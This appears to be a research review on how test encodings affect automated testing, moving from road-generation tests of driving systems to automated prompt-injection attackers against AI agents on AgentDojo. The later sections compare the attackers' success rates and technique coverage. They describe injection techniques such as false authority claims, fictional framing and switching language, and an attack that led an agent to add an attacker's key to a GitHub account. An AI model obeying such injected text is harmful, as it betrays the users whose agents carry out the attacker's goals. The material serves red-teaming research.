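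These results support adding some long jumps to a search, but not scrambling the encoding. Correia's comparison included only encodings that kept all the one-flip neighbours of the direct encoding and added more distant ones. On the shuffled scores of Ebner and colleagues, a test's neighbours give no information about its score, so no method can be expected to beat drawing new tests at random. The redundant encodings did better than the direct encoding there because they kept trying new solutions after the direct search had stopped. A red-teamer could get much the same benefit by keeping an encoding with high locality and either restarting often or making an occasional large edit. This would not make an isolated failure easy to find, but the search could still hit it.

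### Edits to text

The size of an edit to a sentence is a poor guide to how much its meaning changes. "The meeting is now open to visitors" and "The meeting is not open to visitors" differ by one word but mean opposite things. "Guests may attend the session from this point on" shares almost no words with the first sentence but means nearly the same. A token-string encoding therefore has perfect locality if the tester counts changed tokens, but can have very low locality if the tester compares meanings. A model that paraphrases prompts has low locality by the first measure and high locality by the second. Red-teamers also care about the distance between the target's responses, which can differ even when two prompts mean the same thing.

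Researchers have measured part of this for prompts that help a model do ordinary tasks. They convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then check how quickly scores stop resembling each other as the distance between prompts grows. In *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, Hintze (2025) asked Llama 3.2 to spot errors in statements, using two sets of prompts. One set contained all 1,024 combinations of ten optional phrases in a template, and the other contained 1,000 prompts that a program had varied to make them as different as possible. Hintze then simulated random walks from the worst prompts in each set, limiting the distance of each step, and recorded the best accuracy reached. In the template set, a limit of 0.063 was enough to raise accuracy from 0.458 to 0.61. In the varied set, accuracy stayed near 0.086 with small steps and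 rose to about 0.54 only when the limit reached 0.4 to 0.5.

The contrast fits the idea that a template makes a search smoother by confining it to similar prompts. But some of the apparent trapping comes from gaps in the sample. The smallest distance between any two prompts in the varied set was 0.102, so walks limited to shorter steps could not move at all. In Hintze's other analysis, which does not depend on the walks, prompts about 0.3 apart in the varied set had more similar scores than closer ones did, which is a problem for a search that relies on small rewordings.

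The task also matters. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve to the scores of 58 to 96 prompts on each of three tasks, using DeepSeek-V3.1. At a distance of 0.3, the estimated correlation between scores was 0.64 for labelling financial terms, but only 0.18 for writing financial formulas and 0.19 for operating apps. The prompts had already been selected for accuracy, so they are not a random sample. Different search methods worked best on the two tasks with low correlations, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that ruggedness alone does not determine which method works best.

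Neither study measured how much an edit to an attack's code changes the resulting test. A red-teamer could adapt the method in *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026), which makes random small edits to a code, decodes the result after each one, and calculates how strongly successive scores correlate. *ReEvo* (2024) applied a similar measure to a language model's own rewrites of problem-solving rules, so the method also works when a model makes the edits. The edits need not be a fixed size, since *ELMER* (2026) trains a model to control how much its edits change a program's behaviour. Correlations could well be lower for attacks than for ordinary prompts, because accuracy over many examples changes gradually, while a single attack often ends in either a refusal or a failure, with no near-failure to guide the search.

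## What happens when only the encoding changes in tests of driving systems and robots?

Driving simulators let testers attack one target with one search program and change only the encoding, which is rare in language-model red-teaming. In the usual set-up, the search program designs a road, and a car has to drive the length of it without leaving its lane. Whatever encoding the program uses, it converts the road to a list of points on a flat map for the simulator. The simulator records how much of the car left the lane, which gives the search a graded score without a judge model.

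Many of these experiments test BeamNG.AI, the driver built into the BeamNG.tech simulator. According to *SBST Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021), it is given the whole road in advance and plans a path that keeps the car in its lane and close to the speed limit. Its failures therefore come from the shape of the road, not from misreading a camera image.

### How the encodings draw a road

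In a Bézier curve, control points pull the road towards them, but the road usually passes through only the first and the last. With control points P₀ to Pₙ, the position at t, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, is

B(t) = Σ (n choose i) · (1 − t)^(n−i) · t^i · P_i, summed over i from 0 to n.

Every control point affects the whole road between its two ends. If a road has five control points and the search moves the middle one by 10 metres, the road moves by 3.75 metres at t = 1/2 and by about 2.1 metres at t = 1/4 and t = 3/4. *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (2021), which uses this encoding, also notes that each control point influences the whole curve.

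A Catmull–Rom spline passes through all its control points except the first and last, and each stretch between two points depends on only four control points. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) gives an example of a road with nine control points. Moving the middle one would reshape only four of the road's six stretches.

A curvature encoding stores no positions. It lists how sharply each successive piece of road bends, and the program builds the road piece by piece from the start. Frenet encodings work in this way too. If each piece has length s and piece i has curvature κ_i, the direction of the road after k pieces is

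θ_k = θ₀ + s · (κ₀ + κ₁ + … + κ_(k−1)).

Suppose the pieces are 10 metres long and the search changes one piece's curvature from 0 to 0.02 per metre. That piece now turns the road by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Every later piece keeps its curvature, but a point 100 metres further on moves about 20 metres to the side.

On a map, the curvature edit looks like a much bigger change than moving one point of a spline. For the driving system it is a smaller change, because the ground is the same flat grass everywhere and only the sequence of bends matters. The curvature edit alters one bend, the spline edit alters several neighbouring bends, and the Bézier edit alters all of them a little. As with prompts, how local an encoding is depends on how the tester measures distance.

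The encodings also favour different roads. A Bézier road with five control points stays on the map as long as its control points do, but it can cross a straight line at most four times. A curvature encoding with enough pieces can produce roads that cross it more often, though these roads can run off the map.

A program that draws curvatures at random rarely produces long straights. If it drew each value independently and evenly between −0.07 and 0.07, one piece of road in seven would be nearly straight (between −0.01 and 0.01). All five pieces in a given run would be nearly straight in one road out of 16,807. Swat, a tool in the 2021 competition, joins ready-made straights and turns, so long straights should be far more common. If a car fails only at a bend after a long straight, where it has picked up speed, a tester could easily find the failure with Swat's encoding and miss it with the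 curvature encoding.

### Six road encodings against one driving system

In *Analysis of Road Representations in Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Castellano, Cetinkaya and Arcaini (2021) compared six ways of encoding a road. They used each one to search for roads on which a lane-keeping system in BeamNG.tech would drive off the lane, and measured the number of failures and the diversity of the roads.

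Their software also includes a study of the search's settings. Without such a study, one encoding can do worse than another only because the mutation rate suits the other better. The same problem arose in the dispute over neutral networks.

### Searching a learned encoding

*Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) compares the curvature encoding of Castellano and colleagues with encodings learned by a neural network. Its method, RILaST, trains a variational autoencoder on 10,000 tests. One half of this network turns a test into a list of numbers, and the other half, the decoder, turns the numbers back into a test. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes the numbers towards a standard bell curve, so nearby lists tend to decode to similar tests. The search then edits these lists, and the decoder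 turns each one into a test.

Researchers tested BeamNG.AI on roads and a simulated drone on arrangements of box-shaped obstacles. Every encoding used 17 numbers to describe a road and 19 to describe a drone test. One learned encoding was trained on random tests, and the other on tests that a genetic algorithm had first made harder using a quick rule of thumb, which favoured sharper bends for the car and longer detours for the drone. In each encoding, the researchers ran a random search and two genetic algorithms ten times each, with two hours per run for roads and 200 simulations per run for the drone.

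The encoding trained on hard tests did best. Its best search found 4.14 times as many road failures as the best search in the original encoding, and 3.6 times as many drone failures. Searching the encoding trained on random tests found 71% more road failures than searching the original and had no clear advantage for the drone. Most of the gain therefore came from using information about which tests are hard. This fits Rothlauf's conclusion that extra codes help only when someone knows where good solutions are likely to be.

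These figures compare the best search in each encoding, so the edits changed as well as the encoding. One genetic algorithm used edits designed for the problem, such as reversing the order of a road's bends, and the other used standard edits for lists of numbers. For roads, the problem-specific edits worked better in the original encoding, and the standard edits worked better in the learned ones. The published ratios imply that, with the road-specific edits throughout, the search found only about 19% more failures in the encoding trained on random tests than in the original, but about 3.6 times as many in the encoding trained on hard tests.

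Even that comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the encoding, because reversing a list of learned numbers does not reverse the road. The same edit has a different effect in each encoding, so no experiment can change the encoding without also changing the search to some degree.

The learned encoding also had about an extra hour, used to collect the hard roads and train the network before the two-hour search. But an extra hour would probably not let the original search find four times as many failures, and later searches can reuse the network.

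Comparing RILaST with AmbieGen is a better check on whether the rule of thumb alone explains the gain, because AmbieGen applies the same rule in the original encoding and simulates only the tests that score as hard under that rule. RILaST found three times as many road failures as AmbieGen and 59% more drone failures, so building the rule into the encoding worked better than using it as a filter.

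In nearly all these searches, the failures differed from one another about as much as those from random search. One genetic algorithm for the drone was an exception, and its failures were 66% less diverse. The diversity measure compares the tests, not the resulting behaviour, and *Does road diversity really matter in testing automated driving systems* investigates whether varied roads produce varied driving. The measure also covers only the failures that a search found. A search could find very different failures on sharply bending roads without ever trying a gentle one.

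Some evidence suggests that training on hard tests narrowed the encoding. Humeniuk and Khomh tried compressing each road into 14 numbers instead of 17. The network trained on hard roads still reconstructed hard roads to within 0.013 of the originals, well under the 0.025 threshold for treating two tests as duplicates. For the network trained on random roads, the largest distance was 0.15. Humeniuk and Khomh suggest that the hard roads were easier to learn because they varied less. The encoding that found the most failures therefore probably has few codes for failures on gentle roads.

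Random search with the original encoding also cannot generate some roads. Curvatures range from −0.07 to 0.07, and neighbouring values in a randomly drawn road differ by at most 0.05, so at least two pieces must separate the sharpest left bend from the sharpest right bend. The road-specific edits can place these bends next to each other because they can reset a value to anything in the full range.

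### Letting the search change the traffic

Lane-keeping tests contain no traffic, but *scenoRITA* (Huai, Almanee et al., 2023) tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, alongside other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. In two earlier tools, AV-Fuzzer and AutoFuzz, a person sets up much of each scene by hand. Their crossover copies other road users unchanged from one scene to another, and mutation alters these only occasionally. In scenoRITA, the search can change each road user's start and end points, type, speed and size, and whether it moves at all. ScenoRITA found 1,146 distinct violations, compared with 7 for AV-Fuzzer and 37 for AutoFuzz.

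These tools differed in more than how freely they could edit road users. ScenoRITA put 10 to 30 road users in each scene, while AV-Fuzzer used two and AutoFuzz at most four. ScenoRITA also varied the tested car's route, which the other tools kept fixed. It searched for speeding, unsafe lane changes, fast acceleration and hard braking as well as collisions, and it generated about five to eight times as many scenes in the same time. The extra scenes alone would not explain a thirtyfold difference, but one cannot tell from the totals how much the new encoding contributed. To find out, a tester would have to keep the number of road users, the routes and the types of violation the same, and change only which properties the search can edit.

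The narrower encodings rule out some failures. AV-Fuzzer's encoding cannot represent a scene with three other vehicles, or one in which another car makes a U-turn.

### The tool competitions

A series of competitions has given road generators from different research groups the same driving systems and time limits. In 2021, Panichella and colleagues ran five entries against BeamNG.AI. The table shows the share of the entries' roads that were valid in the two-hour round. A road was invalid if it crossed itself, left the map or had a bend too sharp to drive.

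| Tool | Encoding | Search | Valid roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frenetic | Frenet (curvature) | Genetic algorithm that also promotes diversity | 74% |
| GABExploit | Bézier | Genetic algorithm seeking as many failures as possible | 93% |
| GABExplore | Bézier | Genetic algorithm seeking roads with unusual features | 93% |
| Deeper | Catmull–Rom | Genetic algorithm that also favours short roads | 90% |
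| Swat | Chain of straights and turns | Random generation | 96% |

Frenetic and GABExploit triggered at least ten times as many failures as the other three tools, which averaged fewer than two per run. The failures Frenetic found were also the most diverse. It found the most cases in which the car crossed into the opposite lane, while each of the other tools found none in several runs.

The curvature encoding may not explain this result, because the aim of the search can greatly change how many failures it finds even when the encoding stays the same. GABExploit and GABExplore both used a Bézier encoding, but one found at least ten times as many failures as the other. GABExploit's results also varied widely between runs, from dozens of failures to none.

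Frenetic's invalid roads mostly had overly sharp bends. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024) reports an even lower share of valid roads for Frenetic, about half. But CRAG, which also uses a curvature-based Frenet encoding, produced about 96% valid roads in the 2023 competition, so the range of curvatures and how a tool combines them probably matter more than the encoding itself.

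For that competition, Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, ranked the tools by coverage. They sorted failures by four features: how many directions the road covered, how sharp its sharpest bend was, how much the steering varied, and how close the car drove to the edge of the lane. Dividing each feature into ten intervals gave a map of 10,000 cells. The score for one run was

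(cells in which this run found a failure) / (cells in which any tool found a failure in any run).

Each tool's final score was the sum of its average scores on BeamNG.AI and DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images, so the maximum was 2. CRAG won with 0.222, followed by RIGAA with 0.151 and WOGAN with 0.070. The last of the six tools scored 0.006. CRAG's average run therefore covered only about 11% of the cells that all the runs together reached.

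The ranking cannot isolate the effect of the encoding, because the tools also used different search methods. CRAG worked through combinations of lengths and curvatures, RIGAA combined reinforcement learning with evolutionary search, and WOGAN used a generative neural network. But the low scores show how much a developer could miss by running one tool once. They may understate the problem, because the score counts only cells that at least one tool reached. If no encoding in the competition could express a certain failure, missing it would not lower any tool's score.

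*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) describes the 2024 edition, in which CRAG competed against OptAngle and AmbieGenVAE, the search algorithm in RILaST. In Humeniuk and Khomh's own two-hour road tests, RILaST found 3.5 times as many failures as CRAG, with no significant difference in diversity. More recent competitions have instead asked tools to select tests (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025, *ICST Tool Competition 2025*) or to decide which tests to run first (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*).

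Outside the competitions, fair comparisons are harder because many tools come with their own scenarios, simulators and driving systems. Cheng, Briand and Zhou (2026) built Drivora to combine such tools in the CARLA simulator, with a shared way of describing scenarios. That would let a tester keep the simulator and driving system fixed while each search uses its own encoding.

### From roads to prompts

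Chatbot tests already have this shared format in text. A tester could give a template search and a paraphrasing model the same target, judge and number of attempts, just as the competitions gave every road generator the same simulator. The tester would still have to choose edits and settings for each encoding, and a poor choice could make a good encoding perform badly.

An attacker model trained on successful attacks resembles the decoder that Humeniuk and Khomh trained on hard roads. The attacker will probably find more failures of the kinds in its training data and fewer of other kinds. Measuring the diversity of its successes would not reveal that it finds fewer of the other kinds, for the same reason that RILaST's diversity figures give no information about gentle roads.

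An encoding that lists the messages of a multi-turn attack in order can have much lower locality than a curvature encoding, which lists the bends of a road, even though both build a test piece by piece. After a search changes an early bend, the car still meets the same later bends, whereas changing an early message means the target reads every later message in a different context and may answer all of them differently.

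The fourfold gain from RILaST is weak evidence of how well a learned encoding would work against a language model. RILaST's searches edited 17 or 19 numbers, whereas a prompt can contain hundreds of tokens. Every simulation also returned a distance or a percentage that could indicate how close a test was to a failure, and attacks on language models often lack such a graded score.

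## Do different searches of the same language model find different failures?

Damianakis and Psounis ran a prompt-injection comparison similar to the road-generator competitions. They tested AutoPI and three rival attackers on the same target, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, and the same scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents for banking, travel, Slack and office work. Each of its 949 scenarios combines a harmless user request with a goal for the attacker, such as getting the agent to send someone a phishing link. A program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The benchmark also fixes where the injected text goes, so the attackers could change only the text.

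### Four attackers, one list of techniques

AutoPI's list is PIAtlas, a taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis (2026) derive in *SoK* from a simplified account of how a model decides whether to obey a piece of text. Its six classes cover changes to the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason offered for complying, the situation described and the form of answer requested. The taxonomy leaves out the attacker's goal, where the text appears and the method that produced it. Damianakis and Psounis treat the claim that the six classes are complete as a hypothesis that a new kind of attack could refute.

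In each scenario, AutoPI first tries AgentDojo's own standard injection, called the seed. It then writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques and up to three variants of each injection that fails. That makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts, and AutoPI stops at the first success.

The rivals produce their injections in other ways. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, CtH, to write them. CtH learned nothing from training directly against a strong target, because every attempt failed and earned no reward, so the researchers trained it against a series of increasingly robust targets. PIMiner, introduced in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), starts with an empty library and adds a strategy whenever an attack succeeds in a way that no stored strategy describes. It therefore learns its encoding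 from its own successful attacks, much as RILaST learned one from hard roads. AutoDojo keeps a leaderboard of injections, and a language model revises a leading entry, combines two entries or tries another strategy. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as in effect an evolutionary search.

One attempt by PIMiner takes about 24 times as much computing as one by AutoPI. Damianakis and Psounis therefore compared success rates using equal amounts of computing, including any training, which gave CtH 41 attempts per scenario and PIMiner 32. To count techniques, they ran both to 100 attempts and had Claude Opus 5.5 label the first successful injection in every scenario that an attacker broke. Claude labelled each injection three times with its source hidden, and a technique counted if at least two labellings included it.

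| Attacker | Source of its injections | Scenarios broken at equal cost | Techniques in all successes | Average techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, taxonomy sweep | Every sub-technique on the list | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, seed refinement | Rewrites of one injection | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | Strategies that worked before | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| CtH | A trained model | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
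| AutoDojo | Leaderboard of injections | 62.2% (without office work) | 21 | 18.9 |

AutoDojo does not support the office-work scenarios, which are the hardest. On the other three groups, the taxonomy sweep broke 73.6%, although AutoDojo used about three times its share of computing.

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep, but its successful attacks used ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of them included a claim to some kind of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent had an obligation to comply. CtH broke 42.6% of the scenarios on its first attempt, almost as many as the sweep broke in up to 529 attempts. A developer who ran only CtH would learn that the target is easy to break, but very little about attacks based on a fictional situation or an invented role for the model. CtH and PIMiner each had one success in that class and AutoDojo had none, while the sweep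 had 16, covering all four techniques in the class.

Each of the 34 techniques appeared in at least one attacker's successes. Six appeared only in the sweep's successes and three only in the rivals'. The absence of a technique from one attacker's successes is therefore weak evidence that the target resists it. But a label shows only that a technique is present in the text, and an injection that combines five techniques might have worked with just one of them. The sweep's injections are more informative about which techniques work, because they averaged about two sub-technique labels each, compared with five or six for the rivals.

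Switching languages was one of the six techniques that succeeded only in the sweep, where an instruction written entirely in French broke a travel scenario. The rivals' models can write French too, but they probably wrote few such tests. Because the technique was on AutoPI's list, AutoPI was guaranteed to try it in any scenario it had not already broken.

### Scoring AutoPI on its own list

AutoPI has an advantage because it searches PIAtlas and its coverage is also scored on PIAtlas. Damianakis and Psounis limited this advantage by labelling only the text, ignoring which technique AutoPI had meant to use. When the sweep succeeded with its first injection for a sub-technique, the injection contained the intended technique 78% of the time, so AutoPI did not automatically get credit for what it intended.

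An attacker with more successes has more chances to include a rare technique, so they also compared equal numbers of successes, repeatedly drawing 98 per attacker and averaging the number of techniques. The sweep still led, but its lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5. This measure favours attackers that use several techniques in one injection. With eight successes each, PIMiner averaged 14.3 techniques and the sweep 10.1. The sweep took the lead only from about 60 successes onwards.

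Using the seed puts AutoPI at a disadvantage in this comparison. The seed broke 98 scenarios, so many of the sweep's successes are copies of a single text that does not draw on the list. On the scenarios that the seed did not break, the sweep averaged 26.0 techniques in 132 successes, compared with 20.8 for PIMiner and 17.1 for CtH.

Damianakis and Psounis also compared the attackers without using the taxonomy. They masked the goal in each injection, used two models to turn the text into lists of numbers, and measured the average distance between each attacker's successes. With the first model, which they told to represent rhetorical strategy, the sweep's average was slightly higher than PIMiner's, at 0.47 against 0.45. But they had already shown that this model, given such an instruction, recovers much of the structure of PIAtlas, so the result is not independent of PIAtlas. With the second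 model, which had no instruction, PIMiner's average was higher. On the scenarios that the seed did not break, the sweep had the largest average distance with both models.

The sweep's variety is therefore more than an artefact of the labels, but its lead over PIMiner, 31 to 22, is less certain than it looks. A taxonomy built on another principle could rank the attackers differently. A safety filter also blocked some of the labelling calls, which removed 10% of the scenarios that PIMiner broke and 5% of those that CtH broke, and these could have included a rare technique.

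Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust target, produced too few failures to show whether different searches find different ones. The sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios, CtH and PIMiner broke 5 each, and the seed alone broke 4.

### Refining one injection or sweeping the list

The two versions of AutoPI make a better-controlled comparison, because they share the target, the model that writes the injections, the judge and the software. With 529 attempts per scenario, the version that refines the seed broke 67.0% of the scenarios using 20 techniques, while the version that sweeps the list broke 42.9% using 31. The seed version had used all 20 of its techniques by the hundredth attempt, while the list version had used 24 by then and kept finding more.

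Of the successes from seed refinement, 99% kept at least one of the seed's techniques. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that working injections lie in separate regions, one for each technique, and that small edits seldom cross the gaps between them. The result is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't confirm it, because AutoPI prompts the model to write a new variant in the same style, which would keep the search near the seed even if there were no gaps.

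The versions also distribute their attempts differently. Seed refinement can rewrite one injection 528 times, whereas the sweep tries each sub-technique at most four times. Some techniques that failed in the sweep might have succeeded with more tries. The sweep's success rate is therefore lower partly because it divides a fixed budget among 132 sub-techniques.

Concentrating on one injection helps only if that injection is good. AgentDojo's seed was written for AgentDojo, and when Damianakis and Psounis tried it on IPI Arena, a benchmark with 41 scenarios, it succeeded in none of them. After refinement it succeeded in 12, while the sweep succeeded in 14 with the same number of attempts. The margin is small, but Rothlauf's experiments suggest the same conclusion.

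### Searching over the goal and the place as well

AutoPI can vary the wording of an injection, but the benchmark supplies the goal, the user's request and the place where the text appears. ASPIRE's code covers the consequence, method and environment, and a model then writes the user's request to suit them. He et al. compared ASPIRE with three methods that edited only the injected text in fixed scenarios, testing them against Gemini 3.7 Flash on AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. The text-only methods succeeded in at most 0.7% of their tests in any setting, while ASPIRE succeeded in 52.4% in its best AgentDojo setting with a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and using tools.

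The search with the wider encoding found failures of a different kind. In one test, the agent added an attacker's access key to the user's GitHub account, which would have given the attacker lasting access to private code. A search with fixed goals can find such a failure only if the benchmark already includes that goal. ASPIRE's 96 distinct vulnerabilities involved 43 consequences but only six methods, so they differ mostly in what the agent did and where it read the injected text. AutoPI's results differ in wording, and its count cannot be compared with ASPIRE's.

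The difference between 0.7% and 52.4% overstates what the encoding contributed, because the text-only methods had to achieve goals set by the benchmark, while ASPIRE chose its own goals and could concentrate on actions that the agent takes readily.

ASPIRE also wrote the user's requests. For some tests, its instructions tell the model to make the user ask for action, not just a summary. Ma and colleagues found that injections succeed far more often when the user lets whatever the agent reads determine which action it takes. People give agents such open-ended requests, so these failures matter, but part of ASPIRE's success probably comes from requests that are easier to exploit.

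The success rate also depended on other parts of the system. ASPIRE carries lessons over from earlier runs, and without this memory its success rate on AgentDojo fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. It also keeps a map of the routes by which injected text could travel through the agent's tools to a harmful action. Without the map, ASPIRE still had the goal and the place in the code, but it succeeded in 0.0% of tests in all seven domains. The map may be essential for choosing tests, or the rest of the system may be unable to build a working test without it. The attacker model also made a large difference. With the same encoding and target, three other attacker models had success rates between 23.9% and 26.5%.

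He et al. conclude that optimising injected text in fixed scenarios is no longer enough against current agents. This depends heavily on the target. In their own results, VeriGrey, one of the three text-only methods, had a success rate of about 68% on AgentDojo against an older target, Gemini 2.5 Flash, though success was measured slightly differently.

CtH is a stronger counterexample because it also edits only the text but succeeds against recent models. Yin and colleagues report that it broke 72.5% of AgentDojo scenarios within ten attempts against GPT-5.6 Luna and 29.9% against GPT-5.6 Terra. Before training, the same small model broke none. Its prompt and the scenarios stayed the same, so texts that could break these targets were already possible before training, and training made the model much more likely to write them. A success rate near zero in a fixed scenario is therefore weak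 evidence that no injected text would work there.

Even searches that share ASPIRE's three-part code can find very different numbers of vulnerabilities. The version that only looked for new vulnerabilities found 81, while the version that only reworked candidates from the preliminary analysis found 24. That restriction kept the second version from trying most of the combinations that the code could express. The full system found 96, which may partly reflect a larger number of tests, since each of its two parts proposes up to eight per round.

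### Failures outside the test designer's list

ASPIRE can invent new consequences, and people can add techniques to PIAtlas, but either kind of search still starts from what its designers thought of. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls this problem the threat-model coverage gap. A threat model is the set of harms, attacks and situations that a test considers. The gap is the difference between the people a threat model covers and the people who actually use the system. Searching a fixed list more thoroughly does not reveal that an entry is missing.

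Gaikwad draws on precedents from other fields. For years, cryptographers judged systems mainly by the security of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In both cases, the tests were sound for what they covered, and people looking from outside the usual procedure found the failures the tests had missed.

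Gaikwad looked for such a gap in a language model by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English-language benchmark, both in English and machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small safety model labelled none of the replies to the 75 English prompts unsafe, but it labelled 35 of the 375 replies to translated prompts unsafe (9.3%), with between five and eight in each language. Most of the 35 were replies to requests that HarmBench supplies with a passage of context. Those requests led to unsafe replies for 24 of 125 translated prompts, compared with 11 of 250 for requests without context.

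The experiment uses the same list of requests but adds a translation step to the encoding. An English-only search could not have produced any of the 35 failing tests, however long it ran.

But some of the 35 may not be real failures. A translation can change what a request asks for, and the judge may be less reliable in languages other than English. The formula of Chouldechova and colleagues implies that a judge that wrongly flagged 9.3% of acceptable translated replies, but no English ones, would produce the same figures even if the model never failed. Gaikwad checked the translations by keeping only those on which two translators roughly agreed, and the rates changed by at most 2.4 percentage points. Gaikwad did no similar check on the judge. The highest rate for Yoruba, 24% of the requests with context, is based on six replies, which no Yoruba speaker has read.

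According to Gaikwad's statistical test, a difference this large would occur by chance about 1 time in 770. But the test treats the 375 translated prompts as independent when they are 75 requests in five languages, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Gaikwad regards the rates as a lower bound, because machine translation loses the slang and local references that a native speaker would use. That would hold if the labels were right, but mislabelled replies could raise or lower the rates. Gaikwad also tested only one small model from 2024, and newer models may have a smaller gap or none.

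One objection is that developers learn of missing harms once a system is in use and then fix them. Gaikwad agrees that this helps but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so developers are less likely to learn of harms to people whom that news rarely covers.

Gaikwad also argues that automation alone cannot close the gap, because noticing a missing category usually takes someone who knows the setting where it matters. *GPT-Red* acknowledges that people may find classes of attack that OpenAI's trained attacker does not consider. Once someone has named a category, though, a program can search it with little computing power. Gaikwad's whole experiment ran on a laptop in about two hours. AutoPI tried other languages because PIAtlas has an entry for them.

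### How much of the difference comes from the encoding?

These results are most convincing about which failures a search can reach at all. A search limited to a fixed list of goals will not find a failure whose goal is not on the list, and a search that writes only in English will not find a failure that requires a prompt in Yoruba. Neither conclusion depends on the exact success rates or on how well the attacker was trained.

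The evidence is weaker on how often a search finds the failures it can reach. CtH, PIMiner and AutoPI differ in their encodings, but also in their attacker models, training, number of attempts and use of earlier results. PIMiner had also built its library on AgentDojo scenarios with the same target.

The attacker model alone can change what a search tries. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack a deliberately insecure server 100 times each, with the same instructions and software. GPT-4o-mini attacked the file-transfer service first in 82% of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite usually started with the web application. Of the three models run at the same temperature, GPT-4o-mini used 98 distinct attack strategies in its 100 runs, a Qwen model used 69 and Gemini used 48. Even these conditions were not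 quite equal, because the Qwen model was given its full history and the others only the latest exchanges. These are older models attacking a server, so the exact figures may not carry over to prompt injection.

A cleaner test of the encoding would run one attacker model on the same scenarios, with the same number of attempts, with and without the PIAtlas list, and would continue every run after its first success. AutoPI stops at its first success and tries most forms of obfuscation near the end of its list, so it tries them only in scenarios where nearly everything else has failed.

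## How much of the narrowing comes from the encoding, and how much from the reward, the attacker or the target?

CtH's encoding, training or attacker model may explain why its successes used fewer techniques than those of AutoPI's sweep. The cause of most narrow findings is similarly uncertain. Suppose a search breaks a chatbot 100 times, and 90 of the successful attacks present the request as fiction. The table lists possible explanations for that figure and a change that would help test each one.

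| Possible cause | How it could lead to mostly fiction | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Most codes produce stories | Use another encoding |
| Reward | The search learns only from success, so it repeats what works | Also reward unfamiliar attacks |
| Attacker model | The model tends to write stories | Use another model |
| Starting examples | The search began with stories and revised them | Start from varied examples |
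| Judge | The judge mistakes harmless stories for failures, or overlooks other failures | Have people relabel the replies |
| Target | The target resists everything else | Run the same search on another target |

Training with a reward for success is the best-supported cause of the narrowing, because several studies kept the form of the tests fixed and found that the attacker produced a narrower range of them as it learned.

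### Training an attacker without changing the form of its tests

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to draw unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo, rewarding it when OpenAI's moderation system flagged a reply. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 1% to 96% of attempts, but lowered its diversity score, which measures how much the attacks' meanings differ, from 0.24 to 0.02. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the same dilemma, in which automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work.

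To remedy this, Beutel and colleagues had a language model produce many goals for the attacker, each with its own test of success, and rewarded attacks that stayed close to a varied set of examples. Diversity rose to 0.11, and the success rate was 89%. Adding a reward for differing in style from earlier attempts raised diversity to 0.14 but lowered the success rate to 79%.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked the loss of diversity update by update. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote a single message of up to 300 tokens for each harmful request. Its instructions, which named no strategies, and its sampling settings stayed the same throughout. After every two attacker updates, Tava also trained the target, Phi-4-mini, to refuse attacks that had worked.

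The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares 16 attacks on the same request. If r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, attack i gets the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

Training makes attacks with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If four of the 16 succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The four successes get the same score whether they are near-copies or entirely different. If all 16 fail, they all score zero and the attacker learns nothing from them.

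To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it did not train on. Let d_b(u) be the average distance in meaning between the attacks on request b after u updates, as measured by a separate model. The share of the original diversity that remains is

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where both sums run over the requests. One request had too few valid attacks before training, so 25 counted.

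After 24 updates, the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's diversity. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack broke the original target rose from 4% to 85% in one run. In the other two, it rose from zero to 58% and 77%.

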